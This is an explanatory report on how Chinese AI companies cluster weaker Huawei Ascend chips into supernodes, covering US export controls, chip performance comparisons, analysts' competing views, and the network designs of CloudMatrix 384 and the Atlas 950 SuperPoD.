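# How China clusters weaker AI chips, and its state-run intelligent computing centres

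## Why Chinese AI companies build with weaker chips

Chinese companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) cannot freely buy the fastest AI chips, and Chinese factories cannot yet make them. The companies mainly compensate by building clusters, in which many slower chips, most of them Huawei's, share one job over a network. The Chinese state and state-owned companies have built hundreds of data centres to house AI chips, which they call intelligent computing centres (*zhisuan zhongxin*). Analysts disagree about how well a cluster of weaker chips replaces better ones, partly because of engineering questions and partly because of supply. Understanding the disagreement requires some knowledge of what an AI chip spends its time doing.

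### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, and running the model means multiplying data by those numbers billions of times. An AI chip (Chinese sources say "card") is a processor that specialises in this arithmetic and does thousands of multiplications at once. Makers give its speed in PFLOPS, or thousand trillion operations per second. The speed of a whole cluster is usually given in EFLOPS, a unit a thousand times larger.

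The figure depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and speed usually doubles each time the length halves. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's BF16 speed therefore overstates the first chip's relative speed about fourfold.

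The research group Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's prospects, divides an AI chip into logic, which computes, and memory, which holds the data and feeds it to the logic. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, close beside the logic and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. HBM exists to supply data fast enough to keep the logic busy. When memory delivers data too slowly, the arithmetic units wait and the chip runs below its quoted speed. Cheaper kinds of memory can hold just as much data, but they deliver it more slowly.

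How much this matters depends on the job. Training computes a model's parameters from data. The chips process a huge amount of text in batches, and after each batch they exchange small adjustments to the parameters. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working in step, so one slow link or failed chip can hold up the rest.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole request at once. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory on many tokens (words or pieces of words), so prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the parameters again, along with the data it has stored about the text so far, so decode speed depends mostly on how fast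 it can read from memory.

Huawei built two versions of the Ascend 950 around this difference, both with the same computing die. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of a slower memory that moves 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes and moves 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI thinks Huawei puts the memory it can get into the 950PR and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, where bandwidth matters most.

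Many of the large Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them to process each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and uses 40 billion of them per token. It does only as much arithmetic as a 40-billion-parameter model, which suits a slow chip. But any expert may be needed next, so all 600 gigabytes have to sit in fast memory, which takes at least five chips with 128 gigabytes each. To write one token for one user, the chips must read 40 gigabytes. That would take a single 950PR 25 milliseconds and a single 950DT 10 milliseconds. Five chips can divide the reading among themselves if the network between them is fast, since each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need less arithmetic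 but more memory and networking, a trade-off that favours a company with weak chips and good network engineers.

### The export controls

As of early December 2026, the US lets Nvidia, the world's dominant AI chipmaker, sell China an older chip, the H200, under licence. Nvidia has stopped shipping it, and before that Beijing let in only small numbers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain under US export controls.

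The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. The United States has widened them "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Limits on chipmaking machines are the main reason Chinese-made chips are slow. The Dutch company ASML makes the equipment that prints the finest circuits. American officials led an effort to lobby the Dutch government, and no Chinese company has since been able to buy ASML's most advanced tools (Tobin, 2026, *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough*, New York Times). The Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which makes many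 of Huawei's chips, uses an older kind of machine. It can still print finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass slows production, adds cost and increases the risk of errors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

American policy on the chips themselves has changed repeatedly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which it had designed to fit under the American limits. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. BIS began to judge applications case by case in January 2026, and the arrangement included a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States.

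Chinese demand for American AI chips was very large. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals cover chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

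Although Washington had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and issues import licences case by case. The first H200s reached ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent in August, on condition that most of the chips the US allows each company to buy stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

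*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The story also cites an earlier report in the technology publication The Information that Chinese officials had told companies they could import limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

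Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The sales figure also casts some doubt on the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 per chip, when an H200 in a server cost well over $30,000 on the Chinese market a year earlier. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other quarters, or other sellers supplied much of the stock, or the estimate is too high.

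High prices in China suggest that companies still want these chips. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which can only have entered the country by bypassing the controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker graphics card that complies with the American rules. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of that order.

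Chinese companies have also been able to rent good chips in data centres abroad, but a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026) explained that the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already above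 the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify their end users.

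Two further measures are pending. A rule of September 2025 would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. In Congress, the MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) reported on 5 December that the bill's backers hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before the year-end recess, and that it would give allied governments 150 days to match the American controls. The European Commission and the Dutch government object to the MATCH Act. If it passes, it will affect the number and quality of Chinese chips more than any decision about the H200, because SMIC relies on the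 older machines it would restrict.

### How far behind each chip is

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C, and the Ascend 950 followed in 2026. The table compares them with three Nvidia chips. The GB200 is a module that pairs two Blackwell chips with an ordinary processor, and the figures in its row are for one Blackwell chip.

| Chip | BF16 (PFLOPS) | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
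|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | – | – | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | – | 1 | 2 | 1.6 (950PR), 4 (950DT) |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 2 | – | 3.4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chip in the GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | – | – | 13.5 | 8 |

Epoch AI is the source for the Ascend 950 and B300 figures, the H100's FP8 speed and the 910C's bandwidth. The other figures are the makers' specifications, rounded. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that the comparison does not need it.

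Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in FP4. In FP8, the 950 is half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which is why Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with the 950DT slightly ahead of the H100 and at half the bandwidth of the B300. Huawei's chips are therefore furthest behind in arithmetic-heavy work and least behind in the stage of inference when a model generates its output.

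Huawei's newer chip, the 950, also has less computing power than the older 910C. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it on paper, and Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply about 0.8 for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950. Manufacturing is probably the reason. Each 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, and many of these dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei cut its two dies to about 400 square millimetres each. Defects are spread more or less evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and on an immature process the losses rise quickly. Huawei seems to have accepted slower chips to get more working ones. SMIC's best process in mass production also fits only about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the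 TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips twice by late 2028, when the Ascend 970 is due. Almost all of that gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, rather than from finer circuits, and both increase the area where defects can occur. If all goes to plan, the 970 will reach about 8 PFLOPS in FP4, still short of the B300 that Nvidia sells now. Nvidia will also have faster chips by then, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

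### What a cluster can and cannot change

A simple identity connects the speed of a chip to the work that a company gets done:

useful computing power = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak used

The share of peak used is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves on a real job. Papers on training call it model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. It is always below one because chips spend time waiting for memory, for each other and for badly organised software. CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so the real gap between the two companies is probably wider than the table shows.

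Clustering affects the last factor. A fast network shortens the time that chips wait for each other's results, and it lets them pool their memory, so that a model too big for one chip can run across dozens. But the more chips share a job, the more they must communicate and the longer their arithmetic units stand idle. A good network recovers part of this lost time.

To match 10,000 B300s on a job in FP4, a company would need 67,500 Ascend 950s if both clusters used the same share of their peak performance. If the Nvidia cluster used 40 per cent of its peak and the Huawei cluster only 30 per cent, the company would need 90,000. (These percentages are illustrative.) Better networking and software that raised the Huawei cluster to 40 per cent would save 22,500 chips, but they could not close the gap between the individual chips. A B300 at 40 per cent of its peak does 5.4 PFLOPS of useful work,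 while an Ascend 950 would do only 2 even at 100 per cent of its peak. The company would still need more chips to make up the difference, and those must be manufactured, imported or taken from another job.

### What the New York Times reported

Much of the English-language argument about Chinese clusters goes back to Meaghan Tobin's New York Times report of 14 February 2026, cited above on the ASML restrictions. The report is mainly about the chip shortage and discusses clusters in a few paragraphs. It does not call the clusters expensive, though it is easy to misremember it as doing so.

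Tobin wrote that China's AI companies try to get the computing power they need by "strapping together numerous less powerful chips", an approach Huawei has taken. According to the same report, the government has built "intelligent computing clusters", which are essentially state-run data centres. Those clusters need a lot of chips, and experts and people in the industry told the newspaper that SMIC had struggled to produce enough. Tobin also wrote that SMIC's chips are prone to defects and use more electricity than the best foreign ones. SMIC did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The report also quotes a forecast by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies would make about 2 per cent as many AI chips as foreign companies in 2026.

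Several Chinese researchers reported breakthroughs in connecting chips efficiently, and the AI company Zhipu said in January that it had built its latest model entirely with Huawei's chips and software. But according to the report, "so far, the efficiency gains have been limited", and Chinese companies still needed huge quantities of chips.

In the identity, the verdict on efficiency concerns the share of peak used, and the defects concern the number of chips, since a factory that spoils more dies ships fewer. Electricity is not part of the identity, but it affects the cost of each unit of useful work. All three points are plausible, and Epoch AI's findings on SMIC's process fit the one about defects. But the report gives no figures for any of them, and it provides no source or measurement for its claim that gains from linking had been limited. It also predates most of the year's shipments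 of the Ascend 950. The claim about linking is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence by itself.

Chinese AI companies also rent computing power from cloud providers such as Alibaba and Amazon, a strategy Tobin calls expensive. In filings with the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, Zhipu and another start-up, MiniMax, reported spending far more on cloud services than they earned in revenue. The report does not compare the cost of a cluster of Huawei chips with that of a cluster of Nvidia's. Since November, the American rule on remote access has also made renting abroad harder, so Chinese companies rely more on whatever they can build at home.

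## Three views of whether clusters are a good substitute

Huawei's managers argue that a well-designed system makes up for weak chips. Several American analysts reply that such a system needs more chips than China can make. Many commentators in China think the country already owns plenty of AI chips and mostly lacks the software and skilled operators to use them well. Each group has good arguments and accepts more of the others' points than its main claim suggests.

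### Better systems instead of better chips

Huawei does not dispute that its chips are slow. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, explained the company's reasoning in a September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He starts from the premise that chip factories in mainland China will lag behind the leaders for a long time, so a dependable supply of computing power has to come from the manufacturing processes China already has. Huawei decided to look for gains in "connecting more computing resources". It had begun work on UnifiedBus, the protocol that links its chips, in 2019.

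The main product of this work is the supernode, a group of chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Huawei sells its supernodes as SuperPoDs. Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, with Nvidia's NVL144 system, planned for late 2026. Huawei's machine would have 56.8 times as many processors, 6.7 times the computing power and 15 times the memory.

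By the same figures, each Ascend chip is much weaker than an Nvidia chip. Nvidia was then counting each chip as two processors, because each contains two large dies, and it has since renamed the system NVL72. Huawei therefore uses about 114 chips for each Nvidia chip to reach 6.7 times the computing power, so one Nvidia chip matches about 17 Ascends. Huawei's critics calculate the same ratio. Xu argues that customers should compare whole machines. They can buy seven Nvidia racks to match Huawei's computing power, but data moves much more slowly between racks than inside them.

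Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judged Huawei a generation behind in chips but "arguably a generation ahead" in linking them. The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, about five times as many as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Each Ascend chip has a third of the performance of one of Nvidia's, so the whole system has nearly twice the computing power. Nvidia announced a comparable system of 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production, because its many optical links made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

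Huawei accepted the extra power consumption, and Patel and colleagues think China has enough electricity to supply it. China has added the equivalent of the entire US grid since 2011, and they sum up the country's position as "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". On silicon, they stress that Huawei's chips at the time depended on dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

In May 2026 He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the company's approach as a general principle, the Tau Scaling Law, at an engineering conference. Huawei (2026) offered the law as a replacement for "geometric scaling", the steady shrinking of transistors that has driven the industry since the 1960s. Tau stands for time, here the time a system takes to move and process data. Engineers who cannot shrink transistors can still reduce this time in other ways, and *Tau Scaling Law* (Wang,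 2026) lists devices, circuits, chips and software as places to do so. In large systems the time saving comes from UnifiedBus, which reduces communication delays by letting chips use a common set of memory addresses, according to Plant Automation Technology's *HUAWEI Introduces Tau Scaling Law for Future Chips*.

Huawei's Tau law is closer to a design goal than to a law like Moore's, which described a trend that engineers could check against each new generation of chips. Its most novel technique, stacking layers of logic, will not reach Ascend chips until 2030, according to Epoch AI. Until then, the law adds little to what Huawei was already doing with packaging, networks and software. An industry source quoted by the Chinese magazine Caixin, and cited by the business school IMD, said the whole industry will have to adopt this approach and China has merely had to do so early. If that is right,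 Huawei's engineering is sound, but it would not help Huawei catch up, because Nvidia can use the same methods with better transistors.

Another rotating chairman, David Wang, called supernodes the inevitable choice for very large AI systems in his September 2026 keynote. By then Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from the 910C, up from about 300 a year earlier. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) also reports Wang's claim that communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary eight-chip servers. Huawei simulated a cluster of the same size built from supernodes of about 4,000 chips each and found that the share of peak computing power used was 2.75 times as high.

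Communication that takes 40 per cent of the time cannot account for a job running 2.75 times as fast, because removing it entirely would make the job at most 1.67 times as fast. Either communication took at least 64 per cent of the time in the simulated cluster, or the supernodes saved time in some other way. Huawei also chose eight-chip servers as its baseline, although Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips.

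### Too few chips to connect

Huawei's critics mostly accept that it builds good networks, but they object that it is behind on both the speed and the number of its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) tested this with assumptions that deliberately favoured Huawei: production of 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The total computing power of the chips Huawei makes would still fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is increasing both the speed and the number of its chips.

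The Council applied the same reasoning to complete systems. Even on the generous assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 of its 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks. If one SuperPoD equals 6.7 of Nvidia's newest racks, as in Xu's comparison, those 600 would equal about 4,000 racks.

The Council's analysis, published a week after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, argues against those sales. Nvidia's total output is a reasonable point of comparison in that debate, but it is less useful for judging clusters, because a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model needs one large cluster, however many chips Nvidia sells elsewhere.

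Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, gave a better yardstick at a press roundtable in September 2026. He said that six or seven Chinese AI companies would try to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and that this takes clusters of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 chips. Six clusters of 256,000 would need about 1.5 million chips, as many as Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make in all of 2026. About half of that output is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for inference. The plan is just about possible over two years, but it would use up most of the chips suited to training.

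Epoch AI thinks that large systems are where Huawei is "arguably most competitive", but it does not accept them as a substitute for faster chips. With 8,192 chips in a supernode, Huawei cannot give every pair a full-speed connection, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. This is easier for some jobs than others. Running a mixture-of-experts model is a promising case because most messages between its experts are tiny. Larger systems also use more power and have more parts that can fail. Outsiders cannot yet tell how well Huawei has solved these problems, because it has not published basic measurements such as how much data can cross from one half of a supernode to the other.

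The experts in the New York Times report from February also hold this view. Tim Fist's 2 per cent forecast for Chinese output is close to the other estimates as a share of computing power, but it looks too low as a count of chips, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone makes about a quarter as many as Nvidia.

Huawei has moved much closer to its critics' view on supply. In his 2025 keynote, Xu was confident that Huawei could provide "abundant computing power". A year later, at the roundtable summarised in Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), he said that Huawei could not satisfy demand even within China, and that the number of companies training on Ascend chips would depend on "how much supply capacity we will have". At the same event, Huawei announced an architecture that it says can make a million processors work as one computer,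 though the largest cluster it was then deploying and testing had 256,000.

Xu also argued for Huawei's chips on the grounds that no foreign government can cut off their supply. This could justify buying them even if clusters turn out to be a poor substitute. The argument will be more convincing once Huawei no longer needs foreign memory.

### Chips that nobody uses well

Several Chinese commentators think this argument about numbers leaves out a more basic problem. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, points out that China has both a shortage and a glut of AI computing. One leading AI company has stopped accepting new subscribers because it is running out of capacity, while the country as a whole uses only 36.8 per cent of its AI computing power. The commentary concludes that the real shortage is of well-tuned computing with mature software.

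The newspaper's best example is a project whose staff did not know the chips' software libraries. The chips stood mostly idle until the manufacturer sent engineers to tune the system. Utilisation then rose above 80 per cent. The newspaper does not name the project, so readers cannot check the figure or tell how typical it is. It proposes remedies that do not require faster chips. Local governments should line up users before they build a centre, subsidise those users instead of the builders, and bring in professional operators. In the longer run, it says, Chinese chipmakers need better software.

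*中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an essay from the Shanghai news site Guancha, distinguishes "paper" computing power, the theoretical peak that local officials like to advertise, from the "effective" power that customers can use. It suggests that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips may do less work than a well-tuned one of 200. If the chips are identical, the small cluster would have to use more than five times as large a share of its peak as the large one. This is possible if the large cluster is very inefficient, but the essay includes no measurements.

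The essay is stronger on why customers hesitate. A company that moves its models from Nvidia's software to a Chinese chip has to pay engineers to rewrite code, retrain its staff and accept some loss of speed, which can cost more than the company saves on computing. Local governments have reasons to build centres besides serving customers. A centre counts as an asset on the balance sheet of a state-owned company, helps the company borrow and looks good to investors.

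Guo Jin (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, likewise complains that many local governments run their centres like property developments, putting up the building and waiting for tenants. Guo, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, nevertheless thinks that clustering works. In his view, China's strategy of using networks to strengthen computing has brought it level with the world's best in performance, but requires several times as many servers and several times as much floor space and electricity. He does not say which systems he compared.

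Guo also reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, and that the idle ones mostly use lesser brands. If he is right, the empty centres are weak evidence about Huawei's clusters. They also provide less usable spare capacity than the national figure suggests, because companies short of computing power do not want those chips.

### How large a supernode customers need

A related doubt is whether larger supernodes are worth building. *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions*, an analysis by Liu Peilin that Caixin published in February 2026, reports that Alibaba had reached 128 chips per supernode and Baidu was planning 256. Several industry experts told Liu that about 64 chips cover the vast majority of current inference needs. They said that the benefits fall off quickly beyond that number and that manufacturers should work on reliability.

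Someone at a Chinese chipmaker told Liu that every additional chip makes cooling, power supply, communication and stability harder to manage. Systems with hundreds of chips often cost tens of millions of yuan, and the main buyers are large state-owned companies, which buy them for particular inference jobs. Commercial customers care more about the cost of each answer. An employee of the server maker IEIT Systems put that cost at about 1 yuan per million tokens and said it would have to fall tenfold every year for AI to become a basic utility.

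Liu's sources are anonymous, and some work for companies that compete with Huawei or sell smaller machines, but simple arithmetic supports their figure for now. Sixty-four chips with 128 gigabytes each hold about 8 terabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, the size Liao gives for today's foundation models, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which leaves 3 terabytes for the text users are working on. A model with 10 trillion parameters would fit only in a 4-bit format. The sources' figure may soon be too low for the very largest models, though most customers use smaller ones.

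Training is different, and Liao said explicitly that Huawei builds its largest clusters for it. Liao also said that their size roughly matches the memory that the coming models require. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to store adjustments and running averages along with the parameters. A model with 40 trillion parameters would then need 640 terabytes, or about 4,400 chips with 144 gigabytes each, which strongly supports building supernodes of several thousand chips. The Atlas 960E, which Huawei unveiled in September 2026, is about that size. It has up to 4,096 chips, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), and about a petabyte of memory. The reason for using 256,000 chips is the amount of arithmetic, not memory, because a smaller cluster would take too long to finish it.

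### Where the views part

Most of these claims can be true together, since poor networks, a shortage of chips and badly run centres can all limit computing at once. The views conflict over what China should spend money on next. A new memory factory would be worth more than a better network if the American analysts are right. The Economic Daily's view implies that many of the extra chips would be wasted unless the centres that receive them improve.

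"Substitute" also has more than one meaning. A cluster might be good enough to train one leading model and still be a hopeless way to serve a whole country's demand for AI. Five questions separate the optimists from the sceptics:

- Does the network hold up as clusters grow? Huawei needs the share of peak used to stay high from hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI expects communication to take a growing toll.
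- Can the clusters run and train leading models? Liu's experts were talking about running them and Liao about training them, and a cluster that does one well may struggle with the other.
- What do they cost? Patel and colleagues think China has electricity to spare, while Guo regards the extra power and floor space as a serious burden on the companies that pay for them.
- Are there enough chips? Xu agrees that there are not, so the disagreement is about how large the shortage is and how long it will last.
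- Are the state's centres used? If their idle chips are good ones, better management could relieve the shortage within months. If they are chips that customers have already rejected, China will have to make or import others.

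## How many weaker chips are connected to work as one machine

Huawei's case for clusters depends on its networks, and what a network has to carry depends on how engineers divide the job. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, and one chip would take far too long to train it. Engineers therefore split the work, usually in several ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism cuts each layer of the model into slices and puts them on different chips. The chips must combine their partial results before any of them can start on the next layer.
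- Sequence parallelism divides a long text among chips, which then need data from one another's portions.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the experts it needs.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few whole layers, so a chip only passes its results to the next one in line.
- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. The groups exchange adjustments to the parameters once per batch.

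These methods create very different amounts of traffic. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the network design behind Huawei's larger supernodes. Its lead author is Liao Heng, the HiSilicon chief scientist. The paper analyses the training of a Huawei model with 2 trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism accounted for 53 per cent of the data sent, sequence parallelism for 44 per cent, and the other three methods together for 3 per cent.

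In a current Nvidia rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other 71 chips but only 100 gigabytes per second to chips in other racks, according to Epoch AI. Tensor parallelism in Huawei's example took 4,992 exchanges of 360 megabytes. Those exchanges would take 2 seconds at the higher speed and 18 seconds at the lower one, and the chips can do little else during that time. Data parallelism took 64 exchanges of 712 megabytes, which would take less than half a second even at the lower speed.

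A supernode is a group of chips connected by a fast network. A cluster joins many supernodes over a slower network, and engineers try to arrange each job so that little traffic crosses the slower one. Huawei needs bigger supernodes than Nvidia because it needs more chips to do the same work. Eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips do as much BF16 arithmetic as about 26 Ascend 910Cs, and all 26 have to be on the same fast network to share a layer.

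Expert parallelism caused only 1.5 per cent of the traffic in Huawei's example, but some newer models have far more experts. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, has 256 in each layer and sends every token to eight of them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such models usually need frequent small exchanges among large numbers of chips, which are harder to confine to neighbouring chips.

### CloudMatrix 384

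Huawei's first large supernode went on sale in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Xu explained in his keynote that CloudMatrix 384 is the service Huawei's cloud business built on the SuperPoD. Most people use the name for the hardware too.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Huawei engineers, gives the fullest description of the CloudMatrix384. The machine has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Kunpeng processors, Huawei's general-purpose chips. They sit in 48 servers, each with eight Ascends, four Kunpengs and seven switch chips that pass data along. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold a second layer of switches that connects the servers. Data travels over copper within a rack and over optical fibre between racks.

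Each of a server's seven switches connects to 16 switches in the second layer, and each second-layer switch has 48 ports, one for every server. That makes 5,376 links between the two layers. Together they can carry everything the chips can send, so all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at once, which engineers call a non-blocking network. Zuo and colleagues report that a chip loses less than 3 per cent of its bandwidth when it communicates with another server instead of its own, and that the data takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive.

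The network runs on UnifiedBus, or Lingqu in Chinese. A conventional AI server uses one kind of link between processors and AI chips, another between the AI chips, and a third to reach other servers. Converting data from one to another takes time. UnifiedBus does all three jobs inside the supernode. It also lets a chip read memory attached to any other chip or processor without a processor handling the transfer. Software can treat all of this memory, including 49 terabytes on the Ascends, as a common pool. This is useful in inference, because any chip can fetch the stored data for a conversation that another chip began.

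Outside the supernode, the networking is more conventional. A separate Ethernet-based network carries traffic between supernodes, and a third network connects the machine to storage and the rest of the data centre. Huawei wants to merge these two networks but kept them apart in CloudMatrix so customers could keep using their existing equipment.

Xu gave the machine's peak speed as 300 PFLOPS, which is a BF16 figure. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 reaches about 180 PFLOPS in the same format.

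| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Peak speed in BF16 (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
| Peak speed per chip (PFLOPS) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 times |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 times |
| Network speed per chip, each way (terabytes per second) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 times |
| Total network speed, each way (terabytes per second) | 154 | 65 | 2.4 times |

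An Ascend chip has less than half the network speed of Nvidia's Blackwell, but it also computes more slowly, so it has fewer results to send. Relative to its computing speed, the Ascend has about 1.4 times the network speed of the Blackwell. At this size, Huawei has built a fast network that connects all the chips equally, but it uses 16 racks where Nvidia uses one, and much more electricity.

### From 384 chips to 8,192

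CloudMatrix probably stops at 384 chips because its switches run out of ports. Each server takes one port on a switch, so a 48-port switch is full at 48 servers. To connect more chips at full speed, Huawei would need either switches with more ports or a third layer of switches and the optical links to reach it.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, as Xu announced it in 2025, has up to 8,192 chips in 128 cabinets. Another 32 cabinets hold network equipment, and the whole machine covers 1,000 square metres. Epoch AI bases its description of the layout on the UB-Mesh design, which builds the network in levels instead of linking every pair of chips at full speed.

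A UB-Mesh rack has 64 chips on eight boards. Cables connect each chip to the seven others on its board and to the chip in the same position on each of the other seven boards. Each chip thus has 14 direct neighbours and can reach any of the other 49 through one of them. Sixteen racks, in four rows of four, make a pod of 1,024 chips, and each rack links directly to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. Large switches connect eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips.

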